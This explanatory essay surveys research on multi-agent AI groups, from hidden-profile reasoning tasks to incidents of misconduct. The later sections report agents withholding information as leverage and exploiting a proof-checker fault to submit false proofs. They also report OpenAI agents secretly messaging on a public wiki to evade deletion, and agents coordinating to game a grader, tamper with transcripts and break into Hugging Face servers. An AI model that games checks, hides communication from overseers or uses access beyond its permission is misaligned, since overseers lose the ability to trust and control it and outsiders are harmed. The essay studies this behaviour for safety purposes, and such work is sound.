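A group can hold all the facts it needs and still choose badly. Psychologists have studied this since 1985 with hidden profile tasks. Everyone receives some shared facts, which favor a wrong option. Each member also receives private facts, which reveal the right option when the group combines them. Nobody knows which facts the others have.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four agents choose between three places to take shelter. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has well-stocked hotels and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school without much privacy, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails there. Each agent then has one private fact:

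- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the truck.

The first two facts rule out the bridge and the other two rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which still has a road. But none of these facts looks decisive alone, so an agent that knows only about the truck has little reason to mention it.

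The agents share the goal of finding the right answer, so none gains from lying or has reason to distrust the others. In the theory of cheap talk, this is the easiest case. Yet groups running on 15 models averaged 30.1% across 65 such tasks, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1% in groups and about 98% alone.

People have the same difficulty, though they did better than GPT-4.1 on the three tasks that Li and colleagues gave to both. Discussion raised people's accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, a little over half of the possible gain, since people who had all the facts scored 60.4%. GPT-4.1 improved from 0.8% to 23.3%, less than a third of the possible gain, since it scored 73.3% when it had all the facts.

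Anthropic's newer test had groups of four Claude agents choose between two options, such as which candidate to hire. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups running on other models. Single agents with all the facts scored close to 100%. The other models' groups did worse than the 50% expected by chance because the shared facts favored the wrong option. Anthropic concludes that performance rises with a model's intelligence, but the results look more like a jump at Mythos 5 than a steady rise. Li and colleagues found no reliable relationship between how well a model reasoned alone and how well it did in a group.

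To find out where the groups went wrong, Li and colleagues changed how agents communicated in 18 of the tasks:

| Type of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Free discussion, with an extra agent that summarizes each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured exchange, then a vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent reveals all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

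Agents could use the facts once they had them, as the last row shows, but they mostly failed to bring them up. In the structured exchange, each agent twice offered one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, each agent summarized the strongest evidence and what was still uncertain. This worked well even though nobody told the agents that the others had different facts. GPT-4.1 agents got almost none of the gain from talking until they were given a procedure, although nearly all of it was available from the start.

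Simply telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything they knew was less effective, raising accuracy to 46.7% on three tasks. Discussion also seemed to help larger groups less. It improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, although Li and colleagues tested most group sizes on only five to seven tasks.

*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) improved groups' accuracy by using a controller to direct the discussion. After each message, every agent reports how likely it thinks each answer is. The controller then asks either the agent that has spoken least for new evidence or the agent that disagrees most to challenge the leading answer. In some cases, these groups were more accurate than groups in which every agent had all the facts.

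### One liar among four sources

Listening more readily to others helps in a hidden profile task but is dangerous if someone is lying. Anthropic tested this by having an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using only reports from four scripted "scouts", one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports partly overlapped, so it could work this out when a false report contradicted the honest ones.

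As the lies became more frequent, Claude Sonnet models' accuracy at choosing routes fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Newer models generally recovered more of the accuracy that an agent would lose by trusting everyone.

An agent that believes a report only if a second source confirms it would be protected from the lying scout, but it would also ignore every private fact in a hidden profile task, since nobody else can confirm one. An agent that believes every report would accept those private facts, but also the scout's lies. Anthropic therefore argues that making agents generally more trusting or more suspicious would fix one failure but worsen the other.

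An earlier training experiment shows the same trade-off. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained the model Llama-3.1-70B to resist persuasion, to accept it, or to do each when appropriate. The first two columns of results come from trivia conversations, and the third comes from a separate test.

| Training | Accepted a good correction | Kept a right answer under challenge | Adopted misinformation |
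|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 54.5% | 60.8% |
| Resist only | 13.7% | 50.7% | 15.1% |
| Accept only | 66.2% | 41.7% | 85.8% |
| Balanced | 68.7% | 80.4% | 22.7% |

The balanced training worked because it taught the model to compare how plausible it found the two answers. That suits trivia, where the model may recognize the right answer. It would help less with a private fact that the listener knows nothing about, such as the height of the river.

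Teams that compromise too readily face a similar trade-off. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four older models rank 15 items by usefulness after a yacht fire. When one agent had expert knowledge, the team's error was 56% higher than that agent's alone. Telling the others who the expert was didn't help, because they kept proposing rankings halfway between the expert's and their own. But the teams lost little accuracy when one member tried to sabotage them with the worst possible ranking. Pappu and colleagues suggest that compromise weakened the saboteur's influence as well as the expert's.

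Stronger models made better use of an expert when answering exam questions. Pappu and colleagues told teams of these models which member was best placed to answer each question, and the teams beat their best single member on four of five exams. A real team would rarely have such good information.

Mythos 5 did best on both of Anthropic's tests, so an agent can be good at both trusting and doubting. One possible clue is that the liar's reports contradict other reports about the same thing, while a private fact contradicts only the conclusion the group is heading toward. This clue would fail against a liar who invented a private fact that nobody could check. Human institutions deter such lies partly through consequences such as a damaged reputation. Anthropic points out that agents don't yet have equivalent institutions.

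### Help that costs nothing

Agents in a hidden profile task may not realize that others need their facts. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed this difficulty in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. Ten agents running on the same model played for 20 rounds, with 100 pieces of information divided among them. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four particular pieces. A public directory listed who had what, and agents could request and send pieces for free. Agents kept a copy of any piece they sent.

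An agent earned $10,000 for each task it completed and nothing for helping others. A selfish agent would therefore have been indifferent about answering requests. But every agent's instructions were to cooperate and maximize the group's total revenue, so an agent that followed them should always have answered.

The best policy was to request everything needed, answer every request and submit each task as soon as possible. Each task then takes two rounds, one to collect the information and one to submit, so ten agents with two tasks each can complete about 200. A program that followed this policy completed 204. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of that number, while o3-mini, a weaker model, completed 50%.

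To separate unwillingness from inability, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software sent all the necessary requests and the agents decided whether to answer. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask for information and submit their tasks. The table shows output as a share of the 204 tasks for six of the eight models. The last two columns show output under two attempted remedies.

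| Model | Normal | Requests automated | Answers automated | Explicit protocol | Bonus for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 31% | 49% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 63% | 60% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 77% | 67% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% | 37% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 69% | 62% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 81% | 80% |

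The results for o3 suggest that its agents were unwilling to help each other, because they did almost perfectly when they didn't need each other's help. Gemini-2.5-Flash's agents, by contrast, usually answered requests but were bad at making them.

The notes that o3 agents wrote before acting support this diagnosis. In 39% of them, the agents discussed withholding information or using it as leverage, and one called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The agents had been instructed to maximize the group's revenue, which withholding could only reduce. Had they been told to compete, a reader of the notes would probably have blamed the competition. However, the prompt showed each agent what the others had earned, which may have encouraged rivalry.

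Withholding some information can greatly hurt performance on a task that needs several pieces of it. When software made the requests, o3 agents answered 62% of them. If a task needed four pieces and each request independently had that chance of being answered, all four would arrive at the first attempt only about 15% of the time (0.62⁴).

The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling is weaker. Its output fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests, although being asked more often shouldn't make an agent less willing to help. Only 0.1% of its notes mentioned withholding or leverage. Its agents also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which they had all the information, down from 95% in the normal game. The many automatic requests may have confused them. The automated version therefore didn't isolate willingness as cleanly as Yadav and colleagues intended.

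It is also not yet clear whether more capable models cooperate less. Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between general ability and output across eight models, all from 2025, but that sample is too small to rule out a correlation.

For the first remedy, a protocol, Yadav and colleagues spelled out the best policy in the prompt. For the second, they paid agents $1,000 for each piece they shared, a tenth of the value of a task. The bonus almost tripled o3's output and helped it much more than the protocol did, as one would expect if the agents were unwilling to share. But GPT-5-mini and o3-mini gained more from the protocol, so they may have lacked a clear rule more than a motive. Even with the bonus, which made sharing the best choice for a purely selfish agent, o3 agents completed less than half of the possible tasks.

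## A hundred agents racing to prove theorems

Yadav's o3 agents withheld information although they gained nothing by it. In *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, published in September 2026, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind described 100 agents that were told to collaborate but also had a prize to compete for. The agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. The researchers wanted to see how such a large group would work together and did not set out to study cheating, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

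The conjectures were written in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check proofs. They ranged from easy exercises to questions mathematicians had not settled. The agents shared the same core instructions, but each had its own mathematical persona and workspace. They could post on a public board, send direct messages and read a shared library. The system added every proof the checker accepted to that library. The instructions required genuine proofs and warned that the checker would detect any attempt to bypass it and give the submission "zero credit".

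### A shared library and a prize for one

The first agent whose proof the checker accepted got permanent credit for the problem, and no other agent could then earn it. But any number of agents can use the same proof technique, so every agent could still gain from the others' methods.

Suppose an agent has an unfinished idea that gives it a 30% chance of solving a problem alone. If it posts the idea, ten agents (itself included) work on the problem, and the chance that one of them solves it is 90%. Each of the ten is equally likely to be first, so posting triples the group's chance of a proof but cuts the agent's own chance of credit from 30% to 9%. Stein's condition also favors silence, because the contested share of the prize is 100% and no realistic chance of a useful reply would justify telling a rival.

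Agents controlled only part of this decision, because they could not win a problem without publishing their proof in the library. The winner got credit for that problem but lost its lead on any others that the same method could solve. An agent with a widely useful method might have done better to finish several proofs before submitting any, but with 99 others at work, it risked losing the first problem while it prepared the rest. The rule therefore discouraged agents from sharing unfinished ideas and encouraged them to submit finished proofs quickly.

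### Twenty-seven minutes

The run began at 11:18. By 12:15 the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems, about one every 92 seconds. An agent called prover-theta then got stuck and found a way around part of the checker. It later found a more general fault, which let a file pass without proving the original conjecture, and recorded it in its notes for future use.

The system copied the false proofs into the library along with the real ones. Other agents browsing the library for techniques worked out how the false proofs passed and saved the method too. Agents later also spread it by direct message, according to the paper, as quoted in Clark (2026), *Import AI 472*. Within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34 problems.

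The researchers sorted the agents into four groups:

| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the fault despite the rule |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused at first, then cheated |
| Objectors (the paper's "whistleblowers") | 24% | Refused, and warned others or complained |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on real proofs and never noticed |

Of the 100 agents, 38 noticed the fault and 14 of those used it to cheat. That is 14% of all the agents but 37% of those that knew they could. Nobody knows what the other 62 would have done if they had noticed it.

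Competition explains why an agent would copy the method, but not why a cheating agent would share it, since every problem that a newly informed peer took was one fewer for the sender. The method was so fast that prover-theta might have done better to prepare false proofs for many problems and submit them together, though it may not have thought of this. tbreak reports that exploiters shared templates for the false proofs. The instruction to collaborate may have shaped how they cheated as well as how they worked honestly.

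### Why seeing others cheat changed the best reply

The agents that switched to cheating gave three kinds of reasons. Some stopped believing the warning. Prover-mu feared losing credit until it saw peers' false proofs accepted, then wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Others said honest work was wasted effort while cheats took the remaining problems. The third reason was that fair competition had become impossible. Prover-nu tried to win "with math alone" but changed its approach after cheats repeatedly beat it to problems.

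To estimate how much honest effort was worth by then, suppose the cheats emptied the pool at a steady rate over the 27-minute sweep, taking problems in random order. If an agent began an honest proof at the start of the sweep and needed t minutes, the probability that its problem would still be open when it finished was 1 − t/27. That is 63% for a ten-minute proof and 26% for a twenty-minute one. A proof that needed an hour would earn nothing because the pool would already be empty.

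The warning was also weak against an agent in this position because the stated penalty was zero credit for the submission, the same as an honest agent gets for losing the race. Suppose agent A has a 50% chance of finding an honest proof if the others leave it enough time, and that it could submit a false proof before anyone else. Its expected credit is then as follows.

| | Others work honestly | Others are emptying the pool |
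|---|---|---|
| A works honestly | 0.5 | 0 |
| A cheats, expecting the checker to catch 80% of false proofs | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A cheats, expecting the checker to catch none | 1 | 1 |

An agent that believes the warning does best by being honest while the others are honest, and by cheating once they are emptying the pool. As in a Stag Hunt, its best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. The accepted proofs in the library showed that the pool was shrinking and that the checker wasn't catching anyone, and either fact would have been enough to make cheating the better choice. Even if A expected the checker to catch 95% of false proofs, a 5% chance of credit would be better than none.

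A penalty would have to take away something the agent already had. If the organizers also took one earlier credit from any agent they caught, cheating would be worth (1 − d) − d credits on average, where d is the chance of detection, so a 50% chance would be enough to deter it. But the agents had solved only 37 problems before the sweep, so at least 63 of the 100 agents had no credit to lose. Deterring them would have required another sanction, such as exclusion from later problems.

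In terms of credit alone, the agents as a group probably gained from the cheating, because some of the 34 problems were too hard for them. The cheating hurt the agents that kept working honestly and the researchers, who had a library in which nearly half the proofs were worthless. The false proofs made it harder for agents to learn from the library, though they did not use it up.

This calculation assumes that agents care about credit, which had no value to them outside the task. It also predicts more cheating than occurred. Most of the agents that noticed the fault refused to use it, although they faced the same prize and ran on the same model as those that came to use it.

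### Cheating without a race

Cheating can also spread when agents aren't competing. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments in which agents were given programming problems with one wrong test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade them to write code specially to pass that test. One agent's success did not prevent another's. Yet in teams running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

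An agent that sees an accepted cheat learns that the method works and has some reason to think the organizers allow it. To separate the two effects, Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed its recorded outcome. Agents copied it 96% of the time when it was recorded as accepted, and 68% when an extra line added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat. Permission therefore mattered, as prover-mu's reasoning suggests, but most agents copied the cheat even without it. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

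In one respect, these agents had a stronger reason to cheat, because honest code could never pass. Seeing other agents fail also made some of them cheat. When the record showed failed attempts by six honest teammates, 14% cheated, compared with none when it was empty. The response also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so a group running on another model might have divided very differently from DeepMind's.

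Merely hearing about a cheat seems to have much less effect. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) put a scripted teammate in 420 teams running on seven models, again with tasks that no agent could complete honestly. Agents cheated 66.2% of the time when the teammate wrote that it had cheated, 62.9% when it stayed silent, and 55.7% when it wrote that it had reported the problem. Each agent had a different task, and many would have cheated anyway, which left less room for a bad example to raise the rate. The teammate also showed them no working code, whereas DeepMind's library contained a working example with proof that the checker had accepted it.

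### Objections without any power behind them

About a quarter of DeepMind's agents objected to the cheating, although nobody had asked them to police the others. Prover-beta examined the library and wrote to three peers, "I am appalled to inform you that we have been swindled!" It then filed complaints demanding disqualifications and wrote in its journal that it would prove nothing more until the organizers restored integrity. Prover-rho confirmed the fault in a private test, refused to submit a false proof, warned everyone on the public board and quit. Prover-phi suspected that the exercise was a test of the agents' conduct, but still asked the organizers to revoke the cheats' credit and reopen the problems. Several objectors, and even some agents that had taken up cheating, proposed repairs to the checker.

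None of this stopped the sweep. Some of it came too late, since prover-rho said in its public message that all the problems were already gone. Warnings also persuade less once a cheat has official approval. Vaid found that after the same warning in a team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled in the record and 82% when it was labelled "accepted". Without a label, warnings could work very well. When one of six teammates cheated, 61 of 80 agents did the same if nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. DeepMind's library held only work the checker had accepted, so agents who objected there were always contradicting the checker.

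The boycott was weak for a different reason. The cheating agents needed nothing from prover-beta, so its withdrawal did not hurt them and left them with one fewer competitor. By contrast, when the National refinery stopped reporting to the Sugar Institute, the other refiners wanted its figures and promised to report honestly. Prover-beta also couldn't threaten to withhold help later, as a steel engineer could, because the problems ran out within half an hour.

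The agents could not remove a false proof from the library, dispute a claim or punish anyone themselves, so they could only appeal to the organizers. They believed their complaint channel reached the organizers, but nobody read it during the run. Paglieri and colleagues, quoted by tbreak, call this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity". They compare the library to the shared resources studied by the political economist Elinor Ostrom, and want agents to have graduated sanctions, ways of resolving disputes and a say in the rules.

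The Next Web adds that cutting off communication would not have prevented the cheating and would have removed the agents' means of exposing it. This is partly right. Prover-theta found the fault by itself and could perhaps have emptied the pool alone. But without the library, the other cheats would have had to find the fault for themselves, and probably few would have. Agents may also find other ways to communicate when the official channels are closed, as OpenAI learned when its agents used public message boards.

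### Changes that would test the explanation

The division into cheats, converts and objectors appeared again in independent runs, so it was not a single accident. But those runs all used the same model, problems and faulty checker. The 100 agents in a run also read one another's work, so they are not independent observations, and an early message or false proof could have changed the whole run. The converts' reasons come from only five agents, whose notes may not reveal what caused them to cheat.

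Changing the prize rule would test how much the race mattered. The organizers could keep every problem open for a fixed period and credit each agent that submits an accepted proof. An honest agent would then lose nothing when others cheated. Conversions should mostly stop if the shrinking pool caused them, but continue if agents took the accepted proofs as permission. Vaid's results suggest that many would continue. Assigning problems to agents would also end the race, but it could give cheats another advantage. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) that systems that assign coding tasks can come to favor the agents that cheat.

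Repairing the checker would stop this fraud but reveal little about how it spread, because agents would have nothing left to copy. Leaving the fault in place and delaying the publication of accepted proofs by an hour would reveal more. Paglieri and colleagues doubt that repairs will work for long, since agents can keep looking for new faults. Their doubt seems more justified for loosely defined work than for formal mathematics, where a checker can compare the statement an agent has proved with the original, as some of the agents proposed.

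A working complaint route would have to be fast. If the organizers had stopped the run ten minutes into the sweep, they would have saved about 21 of the 34 problems, judging by its pace. If they had taken half an hour, they would have saved none, though they could still have removed the false proofs and reopened the problems afterward, as prover-phi asked.

DeepMind has since tested enforcement by the agents themselves. Its *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, posted in December 2026, ran more than 200 simulations, again with 100 agents and 71 conjectures but mostly with newer Gemini 4 models. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026) gives the main results. When agents had no means of enforcement, 44–50% of all proofs were fraudulent, close to the 48% (34 of 71) in the first study. When they could judge one another's work and impose sanctions,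 they retracted every fraudulent proof, expelled every offender and punished no honest agent. This strongly supports the claim that the objectors had lacked power rather than willingness, though it does not separate the effects of removing false proofs and expelling cheats.

The same powers became dangerous when a dishonest bloc made up about half the group, because it could take over the juries and expel honest agents. Suppose a jury has five randomly chosen agents and decides by majority. If 14% of agents are dishonest, as in the first study, they control about 2% of juries. At 50%, they control half, and each honest agent they expel increases their share of the group. Independent juries and juries of designated "police" agents were harder to take over.

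Such juries still depend on whoever runs them. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which three organizations' agents could report crimes to a central host. An honest host blocked every attempted crime. When the host cheated for its own organization, one of that organization's agents committed 71 crimes over five runs, 39 of them against its own colleagues. Agents filed 42 complaints, 15 of them from within the same organization. The host upheld none of these, but it upheld all 55 false reports and punished innocent agents for them. No crimes occurred when the organizations kept a shared record instead of relying on a central host, even when one of them tried to cheat.

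## OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated

In two sets of tests, OpenAI meant its agents to work alone. It gave them no way to contact one another, whereas DeepMind's agents had a public board and direct messages. In 2026 OpenAI's agents made contact anyway, first on a public website and then inside OpenAI's own systems.

### Pooled answers on a German wiki

Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues made the earlier case public in September 2026, in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They had found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on DseWiki, a disused German programming wiki that anyone could edit. According to the researchers, whom Clark quotes, the agents "asked for answers, pooled results", and shared ways around their restrictions, as agents also did in the later incident. TechSpot reports that the researchers' published data list 14,666 edits under 3,103 agent names between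 May 11 and July 2.

The researchers believe the agents had to look up facts online over several timed rounds and were allowed to read web pages but not write on them. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, infers from the messages that the agents left one another answers because of the time limit. Suppose each agent has a 30% chance of finding an answer in time, and every agent that finds one posts it. After ten agents have tried a question, the next one to get it will find the answer on the wiki 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Posting doesn't help an agent with the question it has just answered, but it takes only a moment, and that agent may need someone else's answer in a later round.

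The agents also tried to keep the channel open. On June 19 they noticed that a human moderator was deleting their pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. Three days later the posts stopped, probably because OpenAI had intervened.

It is still unclear how so many agents settled on the same obscure site. Agents that can't yet talk have to guess where the others will look. Willison suggests that training may have solved this problem. If it rewarded agents that did well with the wiki's help, later versions of the model could have started out knowing where to go.

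*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had written about it. *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) reports that volunteers then found more sites that agents seemed to have used. Researchers told Fortune (2026) that they thought these agents were a different group from the ones in the second incident.

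The wiki posts show only what the agents told one another. For the second incident, investigators could also read the agents' private reasoning.

### A request for help with an impossible task

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program using one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI says in its technical report that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, because the specified flaw isn't enough to reach the flag.

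Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer, but they all installed software from the same internal store, where they could see traces of one another. On July 8 an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 decided that its task was impossible. Realizing that other agents would see what it wrote in the store, it asked for help.

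Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One newcomer wrote in its private reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Agents had been leaving notes for one another on an earlier board in the same store since May, when one asked whether anybody had a file it needed. OpenAI replaced the store on July 6 after an outage, which erased the notes, and agents had a new board within three days.

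Agents with impossible tasks had the most reason to look for help. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task. Part of that difference may arise because agents stop running soon after they solve their tasks.

### What they gained from contact

Within an hour of the first message, one agent proposed a way to work out the flag for any task without breaking into the program. Another agent, which had captured the flag from its own program, confirmed that the method gave the same flag. An agent with an impossible task could not have made this check alone, because it had no genuine flag for comparison.

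Contact also let agents pass on unfinished work. Every agent had a limited reasoning budget, and what it had learned was normally lost when the budget ran out. About ten hours after the board began, a newcomer calling itself PHASEONE[big] (the brackets replace a detail that OpenAI removed) announced that it had the same task as PHASEONE10841 and far more budget left. The founder thought, "They have [large remaining budget], can take over research", and sent its notes.

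PHASEONE[big] soon had hundreds of agents working on different parts of the problem, and some of them passed parts of their assignments on to others. While PHASEONE[big] was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that could be traced back to it.

About half of the messages and files shared information or ideas, and about a quarter were questions or requests. The investigators sorted messages mainly by their opening words and counted replies and greetings as sharing, so the first figure overstates how much information the agents volunteered.

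Meanwhile, some agents were trying to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for private data that would show how ExploitGym graded its tasks. After one of them got in on July 11, hundreds stopped what they were doing to join the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board took part, and the total reached about 700. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13. This was collusion in both senses, since it broke OpenAI's rules and harmed an outsider.

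It is hard to measure how much the board helped the agents because the incident, unlike Anthropic's forum experiment, had no comparison group of agents that worked alone. Wijk and colleagues think the agents reached some milestones that none could have reached alone, but also say that some of the coordination may have been a distraction. The agents were looking for a general way to fool the grader but had not found one by July 13.

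### Theories that the agents could test

Sandboxes sometimes restarted without warning, which the agents called a reset. A reset wiped an agent's recent memory but left its messages on the board, and one agent found messages it couldn't remember sending. Agents wanted to understand resets because they hoped a reset might replace an impossible program with an easier one.

Early on July 9, an agent described a reset and asked whether anyone knew the cause. Some agents thought the sandbox had run out of memory, but this idea lost support when others reported resets while using hardly any. An agent on its own might see one reset or none, and could have believed the memory explanation indefinitely. The board had reports from many sandboxes, including the few counterexamples that led agents to doubt the theory.

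One agent took a much greater risk to test an idea. Another agent had urged it to try something that might cause a reset. The first agent announced that it would report back but never did. Within about ten minutes, the other agents concluded that the damage was permanent and told everyone not to repeat the test.

After a larger wave of resets that evening, an agent announced that the resets came at regular intervals and predicted when the next would arrive. It was wrong, and others quickly pointed this out. But after two more waves, another agent made the same mistake. It assumed the gap between them would repeat and persuaded others to hurry their experiments before a third, which didn't arrive on time either.

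Eventually an agent built a monitor that automatically posted regular signals to the board. When the signals stopped, the others would know exactly when a reset had happened. The agent designed it to help distinguish between explanations of how resets worked, and it seems to have settled a minor point on July 12.

### A mistake they all shared

The agents did much worse at working out how they would be graded. They had read the published paper on ExploitGym, which says that a solution must produce the right flag and use the specified flaw. They concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had found the flag by another route. An agent that had already seen its flag described itself as "poisoned", and agents warned newcomers not to look at theirs.

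OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so any agent could have passed by submitting the one that agents on the board had worked out on the first night. Instead, agents spent days trying to disguise how they had found it, and attacked another company largely to learn about a check that did not exist. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this "a failed metagame", meaning that the agents had tried to work out how to satisfy the grader instead of how to do the task, and had got it wrong.

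The number of agents that agreed gave the theory little extra support, because they relied on the same paper. If five agents each have an independent 70% chance of being right, a majority of them will be right 84% of the time. If all five take their view from one document that has a 70% chance of applying, they will be right only 70% of the time, and adding more agents that rely on it would not improve that. New agents also picked up the theory from the notes they were given. When PHASEONE10841 handed over its work, it told its successor that the grader was strict about how an agent had found its flag.

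The agents also received no feedback that could correct them, because each one stopped running once it submitted its answer. It never learned its score, so it could not share it with the others. Agents that were reset, however, could still tell the others about the reset.

Even an agent that doubted the theory had reason to act on it. Suppose it has the flag and thinks there is a 20% chance that a grader will read its transcript. If it submits now, it has an 80% chance of passing. If it first looks for a disguise, and has a one-in-four chance of finding one that works, its chance of passing rises to 85% (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25). It can still submit if it finds nothing, so looking has no downside for an agent that has budget to spare and doesn't care about the damage.

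Agents tried to solve this problem by arranging for information about the grading to reach the board after they had submitted. One attempt revealed part of a command that the grader used, but the investigators saw none that reported whether an agent had passed. The mistaken belief therefore lasted throughout the period they studied.

### Mailboxes, holds, vetoes and signatures

Over a thousand agents sharing one list of messages soon got in one another's way. On July 9 one of them created a mailbox for itself and announced it, but nobody ever wrote to it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first, did the same, and a few of its collaborators used the mailbox. Another agent saw someone else's mailbox and copied it, and its own eventually collected 124 entries. By July 13 agents had sent about 19,500 messages using mailboxes. A mailbox is useful only if others write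 to it and its owner checks it, so adopting one resembles a Stag Hunt.

The agents also developed rules for shared equipment. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, or VETO to object to a plan, and shared files often had an "owner", the only agent supposed to change them. In one team, a file disappeared while its owner was not answering. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, heard no objection and replaced the file. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

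Other agents followed the rules only nominally. One announced a risky plan, gave everyone about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied. A hold also worked only if other agents chose to respect it. OpenAI quotes an agent complaining that another was blocking its team's work and had "ignored our pause requests".

Even so, one agent's veto could stop another. An agent on a board devoted to cheating wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to request access, using a system that agents had broken into. It asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent gave up the plan.

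Anyone could post under any name, and on July 13 an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Agents then began using digital signatures, which let a reader check that two messages came from the same sender. At least 19 agents adopted them that day and sent 429 signed messages. A signature doesn't show that a message is true, but it protects a hold or an order from impostors. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

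### How much the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 transcripts. To check whether any important agents were missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the senders. They found 99, although parts of many transcripts were missing.

The investigators could not read all the transcripts themselves, since many ran to millions of tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, did most of the reading. It made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule it out. At least 7% of the transcripts also contained false entries, because agents had tested ways of tampering with them. The false entries that the investigators found were small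 and obvious.

OpenAI chose the dates and agreed to the seven questions the investigators could address. It could also remove confidential details from their report, though they say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions without a note. The investigators could not question the main model, and their scope excluded how its behavior arose in training, which only OpenAI has published an account of.

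David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on a company's goodwill for access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some judgment calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

### Why agents helped at a cost to themselves

Agents usually gave up very little to help others on the board, but some risked their own tasks. Sending back information about the grading could make the grader fail the agent that tried it. Other experiments could permanently break the program an agent was supposed to attack. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters to find volunteers, and one agent was told in a message to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath".

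The theory of repeated games cannot explain why any agent volunteered. A steel engineer who gives advice may need some in return next month, but an agent that ends its run has no later rounds. It won't learn the result of the experiment, and nobody can repay or punish it. A purely selfish agent that still had a chance of passing should therefore refuse to volunteer.

**Expected return** is a much better explanation for the ordinary sharing. 

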